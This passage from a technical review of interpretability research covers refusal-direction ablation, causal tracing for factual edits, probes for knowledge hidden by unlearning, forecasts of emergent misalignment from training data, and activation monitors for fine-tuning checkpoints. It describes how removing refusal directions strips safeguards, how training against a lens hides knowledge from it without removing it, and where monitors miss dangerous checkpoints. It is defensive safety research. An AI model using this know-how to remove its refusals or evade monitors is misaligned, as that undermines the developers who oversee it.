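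The same study found that harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing the direction at that layer changed the margin by only 0.1. So being able to read a distinction from a layer predicts the effect of ablation no more reliably than it predicted the effect of steering.

*COSMIC* (2025) points out that the first token can mislead in both directions. "I can do that!" starts like a refusal, while "Here's why I cannot help" starts like an answer. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token after the prompt may contain little information about the final decision. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) measured refusals by sampling replies to 487 prompts. For one distilled Llama model, removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt reduced refusals from 38.7% to 10.1%, and removing one taken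 from the reasoning reduced them to 0.4%. The difference was much smaller for the other three models.

The first-token score is useful for narrowing down candidate edits on models that refuse with stock phrases, but not for estimating how many harmful answers an edited model will give. It also cannot replace sampling when checking whether a released model has had its refusals removed.

### Does locating a fact show where to rewrite it?

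Some methods for factual editing start by locating the fact, on the assumption that the best place to change it is where the model stores it. The usual way to locate a fact is causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one layer, or a few neighboring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

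tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring layer 6 raises the probability to 0.47, the tracing effect at that layer is about 0.51. A high value means the restored activations carry much of the information needed to recall the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether these values predict the success of an edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one layer, to replace each fact with a false one. They tried nine layers for each fact. Their rewrite score is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, if an edit raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

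They then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each predictor explained.

| Predictor | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

If we already know which layer the edit changes, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with higher tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

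One reason for caution is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. The choice of layer may have such a high R² mainly because edits to the last layer worked less well. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing procedures and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They found similar results with a second model, a second dataset and other measures of success.

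Their explanation is that information about a fact accumulates in the residual stream over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added. Causal tracing may correctly identify where the information is, even if that isn't the only or best place to change it.

Follow-up work mostly supports this distinction. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) introduces a tool for exploring factual edits. The tool traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt phrased the fact. This is only one example, but it shows why a single trace is a weak basis for choosing which layer to edit.

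*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with edit success in two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across groups of layers, the rank correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream. Edits to Dream worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. LLaDA's high correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it concerns which layers work best overall, not which facts are easy to rewrite at a given layer. Someone with a new model would not know in advance whether tracing would predict edit success as well as it did for LLaDA or as poorly as it did for Dream.

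Finer localization may be more useful. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that selects individual neurons to edit. On one dataset, the method changed facts more successfully and did less damage to unrelated facts than earlier methods that locate a fact before editing it. This is evidence that choosing neurons carefully can produce better edits, but it does not establish that a stronger localization signal predicts a more successful edit, which is what Hase and colleagues tested.

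For a factual edit with a short answer, it is usually easier to edit a sample of facts at several layers and check the new answer's probability. One can then use the best layer for other facts, as ROME does with its default layer.

### Does hidden knowledge predict relearning?

Unlearning aims to do the opposite of inserting a fact. It trains a model to stop revealing certain information, ideally leaving it like a model that never learned that information. The usual tests check only the outputs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder at each layer to reconstruct the supposedly forgotten content from the activations. The decoders recovered much of this content across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, which suggests that the methods mainly stopped the models from expressing it.

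A successful decoder or probe does not prove that the original knowledge remains. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that probes could recover "forgotten" categories from image classifiers, but also worked fairly well on a classifier that had never been trained on those categories. A network's general visual features may let a probe learn a new category. One therefore needs to compare the unlearned model with a model trained without the forgotten data.

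Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, include this comparison. They studied 398 unlearned models, produced by eight methods, that had learned facts about fictional authors and then been trained to forget some of them. Their score, J-Access, uses a modified logit lens. Before applying the output layer, it multiplies an activation h by a matrix J that approximates the average effect of the later layers:

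token scores = W · normalize(Jh)

where W is the output matrix. The correction is useful because unlearning may change how activations line up with the output layer. The researchers ask questions that refer to a forgotten author without giving the name, and keep those for which the model does not produce the name. They then count how often part of the name appears among the lens's top ten tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. If A is this rate, then

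J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_never learned) / (A_original − A_never learned)

For instance, if the rates are 40% for the unlearned model, 10% for the model that never learned the facts and 60% for the original, J-Access is (40 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.6. A value of 0 means the name is no more accessible than in the model that never learned it, and 1 means it is as accessible as before unlearning.

The median score was 0.69, and 73% of the models had significantly more access to the facts than the model that never learned them. Median scores for individual methods ranged from 0 to 1. Many models with high scores had passed the usual output tests.

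To test whether the score predicts relearning, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a subset of these models on facts about some of the forgotten authors, then tested them on other forgotten authors. They gave the same training to the model that had never learned the facts, so that they could subtract any improvement due to new learning. Models with higher J-Access before this training recovered the forgotten facts faster and more completely. However, the score could not identify which facts would return, so it is better suited to comparing unlearned models than to checking whether a particular piece of dangerous information could be recovered.

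*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) provides separate evidence that something left in the weights speeds up relearning. Models relearned quickly after standard unlearning. A new, randomly initialized model trained to imitate an unlearned one behaved the same way but relearned much more slowly.

Some changes to a model restore hidden knowledge and others do not. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), further training restored the forgotten information, but storing the weights at lower precision did not. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which lower precision alone restored much of the forgotten information. A forecast of recovery should therefore specify the change that might cause it, and the evidence supports J-Access only for recovery through fine-tuning.

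The score also stops being a good predictor if developers train against it. When Song and colleagues added a low J-Access score to the training objective, the score fell, but the models recovered more of the forgotten facts after fine-tuning. The training had hidden the knowledge from the lens without removing it. Song and colleagues recommend using the score as an independent check, and not as a training target without further validation.

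## Can training data show in advance what a fine-tune will do?

A forecast based on the training data could let developers avoid a bad fine-tune instead of detecting it afterwards. Reading the examples isn't always enough, because models can become broadly misaligned after training on code with unmentioned security flaws or on wrong answers to math questions. The original model's activations may help, because they show how that model represents each example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites work in which signals available before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the resulting model would be.

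### Projecting examples onto a trait direction

The study that introduced persona vectors made the main proposal, which is to look for a trait in the training data before fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study based this on a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait. For example, if the training answers lie far along the vector for evil when the original model processes them, training on them should make the model more evil.

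Such a vector, v, is a difference of means between the original model's replies under system prompts that describe an evil assistant and an ethical one. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe two ways of scoring a training example with it:

Vector Filter = v · a(x, y)

Projection Difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the training answer, y′ is the answer the original model would write, and a is the activation when the model reads the prompt and answer. Suppose v is (1, 0). In the first example, the training answer has the activation (4, 1) and the model's own answer has (4, 0). In the second, the activations are (3, 2) and (1, 2). The Vector Filter scores are 4 and 3, but the Projection Differences are 0 and 2. The first example looks worse if only the training answer is considered, but it would teach the model nothing new about the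 trait.

### Adding gradients

Kowal and colleagues' own method, Concept Influence, also considers how training on an example would change the weights. It builds on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had more weight. An ordinary influence function looks at the effect on a particular test answer, and it often picks out examples that merely share wording with that answer. Concept Influence looks at the effect on the trait direction instead:

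influence = −g_v · H⁻¹g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the training loss on example z, g_v is the gradient of the model's projection on v for a test answer, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss. If H is the identity matrix, g_v = (1, 2), and g_z = (−3, 1), then the influence is −(−3 + 2) = 1, so training on the example should strengthen the trait. Kowal and colleagues show that Projection Difference is a rough approximation of this formula and that the Vector Filter is a rougher one.

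Concept Influence and other methods for ranking training examples were tested on four datasets, each half benign and half flawed. The flawed halves contained biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and math mistakes. After each method ranked the examples, those at one end of the ranking were removed, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on the rest, and a judge model scored how evil its replies were. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, but training on a highly ranked subset gave a score about ten times as high.

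The projections did nearly as well on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the questions used to test for evil. They were less reliable on the math mistakes, where the Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. For sycophancy, Projection Difference beat Concept Influence on the opinions and medical data.

Concept Influence, as tested, can't forecast what a new fine-tune will do, because it relies on answers from the already fine-tuned model, which a judge first ranks for the trait. The projections need only the original model and are also faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence.

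The Vector Filter also did best on a real dataset of conversations with assistants. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data.

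### From ranking examples to comparing datasets

A method for cleaning up one dataset only has to rank the examples correctly against each other. Deciding whether a dataset is safe to use requires scores that are comparable across datasets, and projection has done worse at this.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote wrong answers to questions about math, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness. None of the answers had harmful content. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions after fine-tuning on the mildly wrong math answers, and to more than 60% after fine-tuning on the most wrong ones.

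The researchers also projected all 20 datasets onto persona vectors in an untuned model. Within each subject, the projection onto dishonesty rose with wrongness, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.80. But the subjects had different baselines, and across all 20 datasets the correlation between this projection and measured misalignment was only 0.05. The correlation was 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism, so some traits were predictive across subjects. Someone screening new data would have to know in advance which traits those were.

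A second experiment kept the false claim the same and changed only how the data presented it. For example, two datasets both stated that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union. For one, the researchers told a model to assert the claim and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. They left these instructions out of the training data. The first kind of dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts tested, but the two kinds had similar projections on most traits. Only the sycophancy projections differed consistently, and this may reflect the instruction to assert the claim. Ordinary content filters flagged at most about 2% of the examples in any of these datasets.

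The model's belief did track the misalignment. Across the facts, the more a fine-tuned model still represented the true version as true, the more misaligned it was (a correlation of 0.96, leaving out one exception). This can be measured only after fine-tuning, but a related measurement needs only the original model. In each of the four subjects, the original model's disbelief in the training answers correlated at more than 0.8 with later misalignment. This is a promising way to forecast misalignment, although each subject has only five levels of wrongness. The original model's disbelief also can't explain why two presentations of the same claim had different effects, because it is the same in both cases.

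A useful forecast may not require activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each dataset and rate how coherently it pushed toward a given type of misbehavior and how broadly it pushed toward misbehavior in general. A regression combined these ratings with how often that type had emerged in earlier fine-tunes and how often the original model already showed it. The regression predicted which types of misbehavior would increase, with an AUROC of 0.80 on new datasets and stronger models than those used to fit it. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly for a forecast. The study measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for free text. The other methods in the comparison also relied on text or past results, so it is unclear whether projection would have done better.

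### The same data can have different effects

Data alone also can't fully determine the outcome, because the same data can produce different behavior under different fine-tuning methods. The clearest evidence comes from Drake and Eberstadt (2026), *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, then sampled answers to eight questions unrelated to code. LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and full fine-tuning 0.3%. Any score computed only from the original model and the data would be the same for both.

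The methods' initial differences in learning rate and software don't explain the result. When Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA with the same software and learning rate as full fine-tuning, the rate was 3.5% for LoRA and 0.1% for full fine-tuning. LoRA's rate also varied with the random seed. Four of five runs with different seeds had rates between 2.9% and 5.5%, while the fifth had a rate of 0.1%.

The fine-tuning method mattered much less for openly harmful data. Models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning. Forecasts based only on training data may therefore work best on data that an ordinary content filter would already catch.

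The effects of a fine-tune also depend on the model and the training procedure. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models showed consistent emergent misalignment, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the training task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that fine-tunes with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. A useful forecast would therefore have to account for more than the training data, and predict the kinds of misbehavior as well as the overall rate.

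### Movement along the persona axis

Drake and Eberstadt built a persona axis, P, to see how the effects of LoRA and full fine-tuning differed. P is the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned answers, taken from LoRA models that had become misaligned. They ran the original and fine-tuned models over a fixed set of answers and calculated the cosine similarity between the change in activations and P. A positive value means fine-tuning moved the model toward the misaligned persona.

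They first used the same answers from which they had built P, then repeated the measurement on 200 answers the original model had written to other questions. The table shows fine-tunes of the instruct model on insecure code, with one run per row.

| Fine-tune | Drift toward P, original answers | Drift toward P, independent answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 | 10.4% |
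| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 | 0.1% |

On the original answers, LoRA moved the model toward the persona (a positive value) and full fine-tuning moved it away (a negative value). On the independent answers, every value was negative, and only the ranking of the models stayed the same. Anyone who treated only positive values as a warning would therefore have approved the rank-1 model, the most misaligned of the four. For fine-tunes of the base model, which has had no instruction training, the value was positive for the rank-32 adapter and negative for full fine-tuning on both sets of answers.

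Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona whether the training code was insecure or secure. Over four runs, the average cosine on the original answers was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code. With LoRA, the data made a difference, since secure code produced almost no movement along P.

These measurements come from models that had already been fine-tuned. A forecast requires a suitable direction before fine-tuning, and the training text may not supply one. Drake and Eberstadt ran bad and good medical advice through the original model and took the difference between the mean activations, then built similar directions for risky financial and extreme-sports advice. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers about 2% of the time, compared with about 1% for random directions, and none passed the significance test they had fixed in advance.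 Full fine-tuning on each of the three datasets had made models misaligned.

### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

Contrasting speakers has worked better than contrasting datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. Since the answers are the same, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf took the four main directions of difference in each of four subject areas. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with the 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

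Adding this shared structure to the original model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, so the structure can produce this behavior without fine-tuning. It may also form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions taken from early in pretraining still steered the finished OLMo-3-7B.

The remaining problem is to predict whether a particular dataset will make a model use such a persona. Nadaf tried to do this by calculating the first training step's weight change from the original model, then estimating how far that change would shift the model's preference from prepared aligned answers toward misaligned ones. Across 75 groups of prompts, the estimate correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shift as training continued for up to 375 steps.

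However, the estimate mostly predicted which prompts were easy to shift, not which data were dangerous. The estimated shift toward misaligned answers was larger for an ordinary chat dataset than for insecure code. Nadaf also trained models on the same code presented as educational material, which should be safer. In generated text, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

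### Does the persona help the model fit the data?

Drake and Eberstadt's loss-based probe measures whether moving toward the persona would reduce the training loss. (It is a measurement, not a trained classifier like the probes discussed earlier.) They nudge the activations along P while the model reads the training answers, and calculate

slope = change in training loss / size of the nudge

If a nudge of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.05, the slope is −0.5, and the persona helps the model fit the data.

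Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA has limited capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it reduces the loss more easily by strengthening an existing persona. Full fine-tuning can learn the skill directly. This explanation fits their results, but both methods start from the same model, so the starting slope can't predict whether fine-tuning will strengthen the persona or teach the skill directly. Secure code also had a fairly steep slope but didn't cause misalignment.

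They then compared four datasets by measuring the slope in models that had already undergone full fine-tuning. The table gives the size of the slope for each dataset and a separate rating of how openly harmful the training answers were.

| Training data | Harm rating | Size of slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
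| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The slope ranks the four datasets perfectly by misalignment, while the harm rating has a Spearman correlation of only 0.2 with misalignment. But a random score would rank four datasets correctly one time in 24. Each result also comes from a single random seed, and the slopes were available only after the fine-tuning whose outcome they are supposed to predict. In a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the medical data, the slope was just 0.013, even though about 24% of the model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt call the probe tentative.

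### Does controlling the direction control the trait?

If a persona direction caused a model to learn misalignment, pushing the model away from it during training should reduce the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tried this during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They subtracted the persona direction from the activations throughout training but not during testing. The table shows average rates of misaligned answers over three runs at each size.

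| Model | No steering | Steered away from persona | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Steering models away from the persona direction during training made them more misaligned in every run. The researchers' explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the data requires a value of 5 along the persona direction. If steering subtracts 3, training must adjust the weights to produce 8, and the model stays at 8 when the steering stops. Compensation would also explain why adding a persona vector during training kept models from acquiring the trait, a result that Drake and Eberstadt attribute to the original persona-vector study.

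Removing the direction entirely instead sets the value along it to zero whatever the weights produce, so increasing that value does not lower the training loss. When Drake and Eberstadt did this during LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell to between 0.8% and 1.6%, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% when they removed a random direction. Nadaf removed the shared persona structure during training and reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data.

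Steering toward the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code did not create the trait either. The 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 0.5% of the time both with and without steering. A direction can therefore be a good signal of a trait without controlling how a model learns it, and a developer who subtracts a suspicious direction during training may strengthen the trait it represents.

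## Do activations during fine-tuning show that behavior has changed?

If a developer can't tell from the training data what a fine-tune will do, they can still check the model while it trains. Training programs usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. One method, Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitoring, uses each checkpoint's activations to estimate how often it gives misaligned answers.

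### How trait-space monitoring works

The monitor uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. The researchers build a direction d for each trait in the same way as the harmlessness direction described earlier. They combine five system prompts for the trait and five against it with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations on each side. They take all seven directions from one layer, which they chose because steering there strongly affected the model's replies without making them incoherent.

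The directions then stay fixed. At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 neutral prompts, such as a question about music or a request for advice about loneliness. If h̄₀ is the mean activation on these prompts before fine-tuning and h̄ₖ is the mean at checkpoint k, the drift along a trait is

drift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d / ‖h̄₀‖

Suppose the mean activation moves from (8, 6), which has length 10, to (6, 7), a change of (−2, 1). Let the harmlessness direction be (1, 0) and the honesty direction be (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the change onto each direction and dividing by the original length gives drifts of −0.2 and −0.04, so the model has moved mostly away from harmlessness. Dividing by the original length makes drifts comparable across models, since one model's activations can be about 80 times as long as another's.

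The seven drifts form a drift vector, and a regression turns this vector into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. Each model has its own regression, fitted on earlier fine-tunes of that model. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The researchers measured the actual rate of misaligned answers at a checkpoint by having the model answer 72 questions once each. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The rate is the share of answers that score below 30, after excluding refusals, incoherent replies and stray code. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its rate is above 6%. If no answers are excluded, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers counts as safe (5.6%), and one with five counts as dangerous (6.9%).

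### Results on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor on LoRA fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The calibration data were insecure code, bad medical advice, math problems, and a mostly benign set in which the assistant complies with a few harmful requests. They then tested the monitor on risky financial advice, subtle misinformation from professional advisers, and number sequences with negative associations.

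The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. The table compares the monitor with regressions on other signals.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait drifts | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along one persona vector (evil) | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
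| Drift along the main axis of the trait space | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of drift in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Overall size of activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The trait directions do contain relevant information. When the researchers replaced them with seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%.

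But the monitor's advantage also depends on the type of regression. A linear regression on the seven trait drifts missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.936, slightly worse than the 0.957 for the seven main directions of drift. A third type, gradient boosting, missed only 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. Tests on the calibration data had not clearly favored the random forest over gradient boosting, so a developer could reasonably have chosen gradient boosting and had more false alarms.

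The SAE baseline was also weaker than it could have been, with only 256 features and a few seconds of training on a small sample of activations. Its features still ranked checkpoints well with gradient boosting, which raised the AUROC to 0.975, but they gave poor estimates of the rate near the 6% threshold.

Of the 36 runs, 24 became dangerous. In 20 of these, the monitor raised its first alarm before the measured rate crossed 6% (four runs) or at the same checkpoint (16 runs). In the other four, the alarm came later. The average lead was only 0.4 training steps, much less than the ten steps between checkpoints. A single answer can also change which checkpoint counts as the first dangerous one, so a lead or delay of one checkpoint may not mean much.

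All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, which is mildly encouraging. Still, the monitor mainly detects changes in behavior that have already happened, with less work than sampling, and seldom predicts them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings comes from researchers analyzing completed training runs. It argues that such signals need tests in which researchers make predictions before they know the outcome.

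### Why the size of the drift is not enough

The main axis in the table is the weighted sum of the seven drifts that varies most between runs. It accounts for 78.6% of the variation, and movement along it mostly means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The distance moved along this axis might therefore seem a good measure of danger. In Llama and Gemma, for instance, harmless math training and training on bad medical advice moved the activations in almost the same direction and differed mainly in how far they moved them.

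However, different changes can produce the same weighted sum. Suppose there are only two traits, harmlessness and honesty, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. One fine-tuned model has drifts of −0.5 and 0, and another has drifts of −0.2 and −0.4. Both have a weighted sum of −0.4, although the first lost only harmlessness and the second lost more honesty than harmlessness.

Two fine-tunes of Llama each moved about 0.49 along the main axis, or roughly half the length of the original mean activation. The one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation gave them 29.2% of the time. The two models drifted differently on the individual traits, so a regression on all seven traits could distinguish them.

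A controlled experiment tested the same point by fine-tuning models on either reckless or safety-conscious stories, paired with the same prompts about extreme sports. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 26.4% of answers were misaligned after training on the reckless stories, compared with at most 0.5% after the safe ones. In Llama, the safe stories still caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones. The monitor estimated a misalignment rate of 3.4% for the safe version, when the actual rate was 0%, and 16.3% for the reckless version, when the actual rate was 22.2%.

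Across all checkpoints in this experiment, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints. All the missed checkpoints had measured rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold.

The monitor may work with fewer than seven traits, but keeping all seven is probably safer than trying to choose the best few. When the researchers dropped traits one at a time, using only the calibration data to decide which, honesty was the last one left. A monitor using honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test. But a different selection rule, also based only on the calibration data, led to a monitor using harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, which missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint. The most informative traits also differed between models.

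### Full fine-tuning

The size of the drift is even less informative when training updates all of the weights. Under LoRA, drift along the main axis grew for about 60 steps, so it gave some indication of how far the model had moved toward misalignment, but under full fine-tuning it leveled off by step 10.

For example, drift might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at three successive LoRA checkpoints as misalignment rises, but 0.3 at all three checkpoints under full fine-tuning. A regression on drift alone would give the three full fine-tuning checkpoints the same estimate, even if their behavior differs.

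When Nghiem and colleagues applied the LoRA monitor to full fine-tunes without changing it, it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged no safe ones. A random forest using only the main axis missed 34.8%. The seven-trait monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its estimates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed behavioral measurements from the full fine-tunes to find that threshold.

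The direction of the drift changed much less than its timing. On the harmful-advice datasets, the LoRA and full fine-tuning drift vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. Drake and Eberstadt found opposite movements along their persona axis, possibly because they used insecure code rather than harmful advice.

### Where the monitor needed recalibration

The effects of other changes ranged from minor to severe. Each cell in the table gives the share of dangerous checkpoints missed, then the share of safe checkpoints flagged.

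| Change | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| New model, Phi-4 (14B) | 0% / 7.4% | 0% / 5.9% |
| New model, Qwen2.5 14B | 100% / 0% | 16.4% / 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 21.7% / 0% | 8.9% / 2.6% (new threshold only) |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

For the two larger models, the first column shows results from a monitor fitted on the four smaller ones. The monitor worked on Phi-4 but never raised a correct alarm on Qwen2.5 14B, even though one of those four was also a Qwen. A developer would not have known which result to expect without measuring some behavior.

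The hardest case was a model that started out misaligned, probably because the monitor measures change from the starting point and a model that stays misaligned shows little drift. Even after recalibration, the monitor flagged every checkpoint at any alarm threshold from 5% to 15%. The best compromise was a threshold of around 22%, where it missed 21% of the checkpoints above that threshold and flagged 10% of those below it.

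Longer training required a different monitor. The researchers trained models for 626 steps, about five times as long as before, on either risky financial advice or Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Drift also accumulated during training on Alpaca, and an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of the Alpaca checkpoints, although none was dangerous.

They therefore added a long benign run to the calibration data and used three predictors: drift along the main axis, the training step, and the ratio of the two. This version caught every dangerous checkpoint and flagged at most 2.8% of any model's Alpaca checkpoints. But adding the seven trait drifts to a classifier of the same type made it flag 95% of Llama's Alpaca checkpoints.

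The simpler version worked well only within a narrow range of thresholds. It raised an alarm when the estimated probability of danger exceeded 0.5. At 0.6 it would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and at 0.4 it would have flagged 25% of Qwen's safe ones.

When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the system prompts that define the traits, the monitor's AUROC in the main test hardly changed (0.984), but the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. The rewording thus affected the monitor's estimates of misalignment rates more than its ranking of checkpoints.

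Fine-tuning may also change what the fixed directions represent. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) re-estimated the refusal direction during instruction tuning in three models and found that it rotated away from the original, most sharply early in training. A regression fitted on similar fine-tunes could partly correct for such a rotation, but a new training method might rotate the directions differently.

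### The need for labeled runs

Calibrating the monitor takes a lot of sampling. For each model, the researchers measured behavior at 156 checkpoints with 72 questions per checkpoint, which comes to about 11,000 answers. GPT-4o judged each answer twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. That much sampling makes sense for a company that fine-tunes the same model many times, but not for someone who wants to check a single fine-tune.

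The labeled runs must also include dangerous ones. Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and then tested the monitor on it. The monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints on Llama and all of them on Qwen and Gemma.

The main test was easier than this because its new datasets resembled the calibration data more than they might seem to. None of the number-sequence runs became dangerous, so every dangerous test run involved harmful advice, and the calibration data already contained harmful medical advice.

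A further experiment suggests that the calibration data need not cover the same subject as the test data. The researchers removed all harmful advice from an expanded calibration set and tested the monitor on harmful advice. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration data included the reckless sports stories, and 68% when it didn't. Without those stories, Qwen and Gemma had no dangerous calibration checkpoints, and the monitor missed every dangerous test checkpoint on both models.

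This failure occurs because a random forest predicts by averaging rates in its training data. If none of those rates exceeds 6%, it can never predict a rate above 6%, so a developer can't learn anything from the absence of an alarm.

The labels also depend on the behavioral test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that a single misalignment rate varies with the judge, the threshold and the prompts. Nghiem and colleagues checked the effect of the judge by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rescore the answers from the final checkpoints of all 36 test runs. It sometimes disagreed with the original judge about individual answers, but the two agreed on which of the 36 models were dangerous. The monitor's verdicts also matched those of a separate 140-prompt safety test at 96.4% of checkpoints. These results make it unlikely that the monitor had only learned the quirks of one judge or one set of questions.

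### Can activations change while behavior stays the same?

A change in activations is hard to interpret without behavioral labels. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) measured how activations reorganize during fine-tuning but did not try to predict a particular behavior. They used persistent homology, a mathematical method for describing the shape of a cloud of points. Here, each point is the model's activation at the last token of one prompt.

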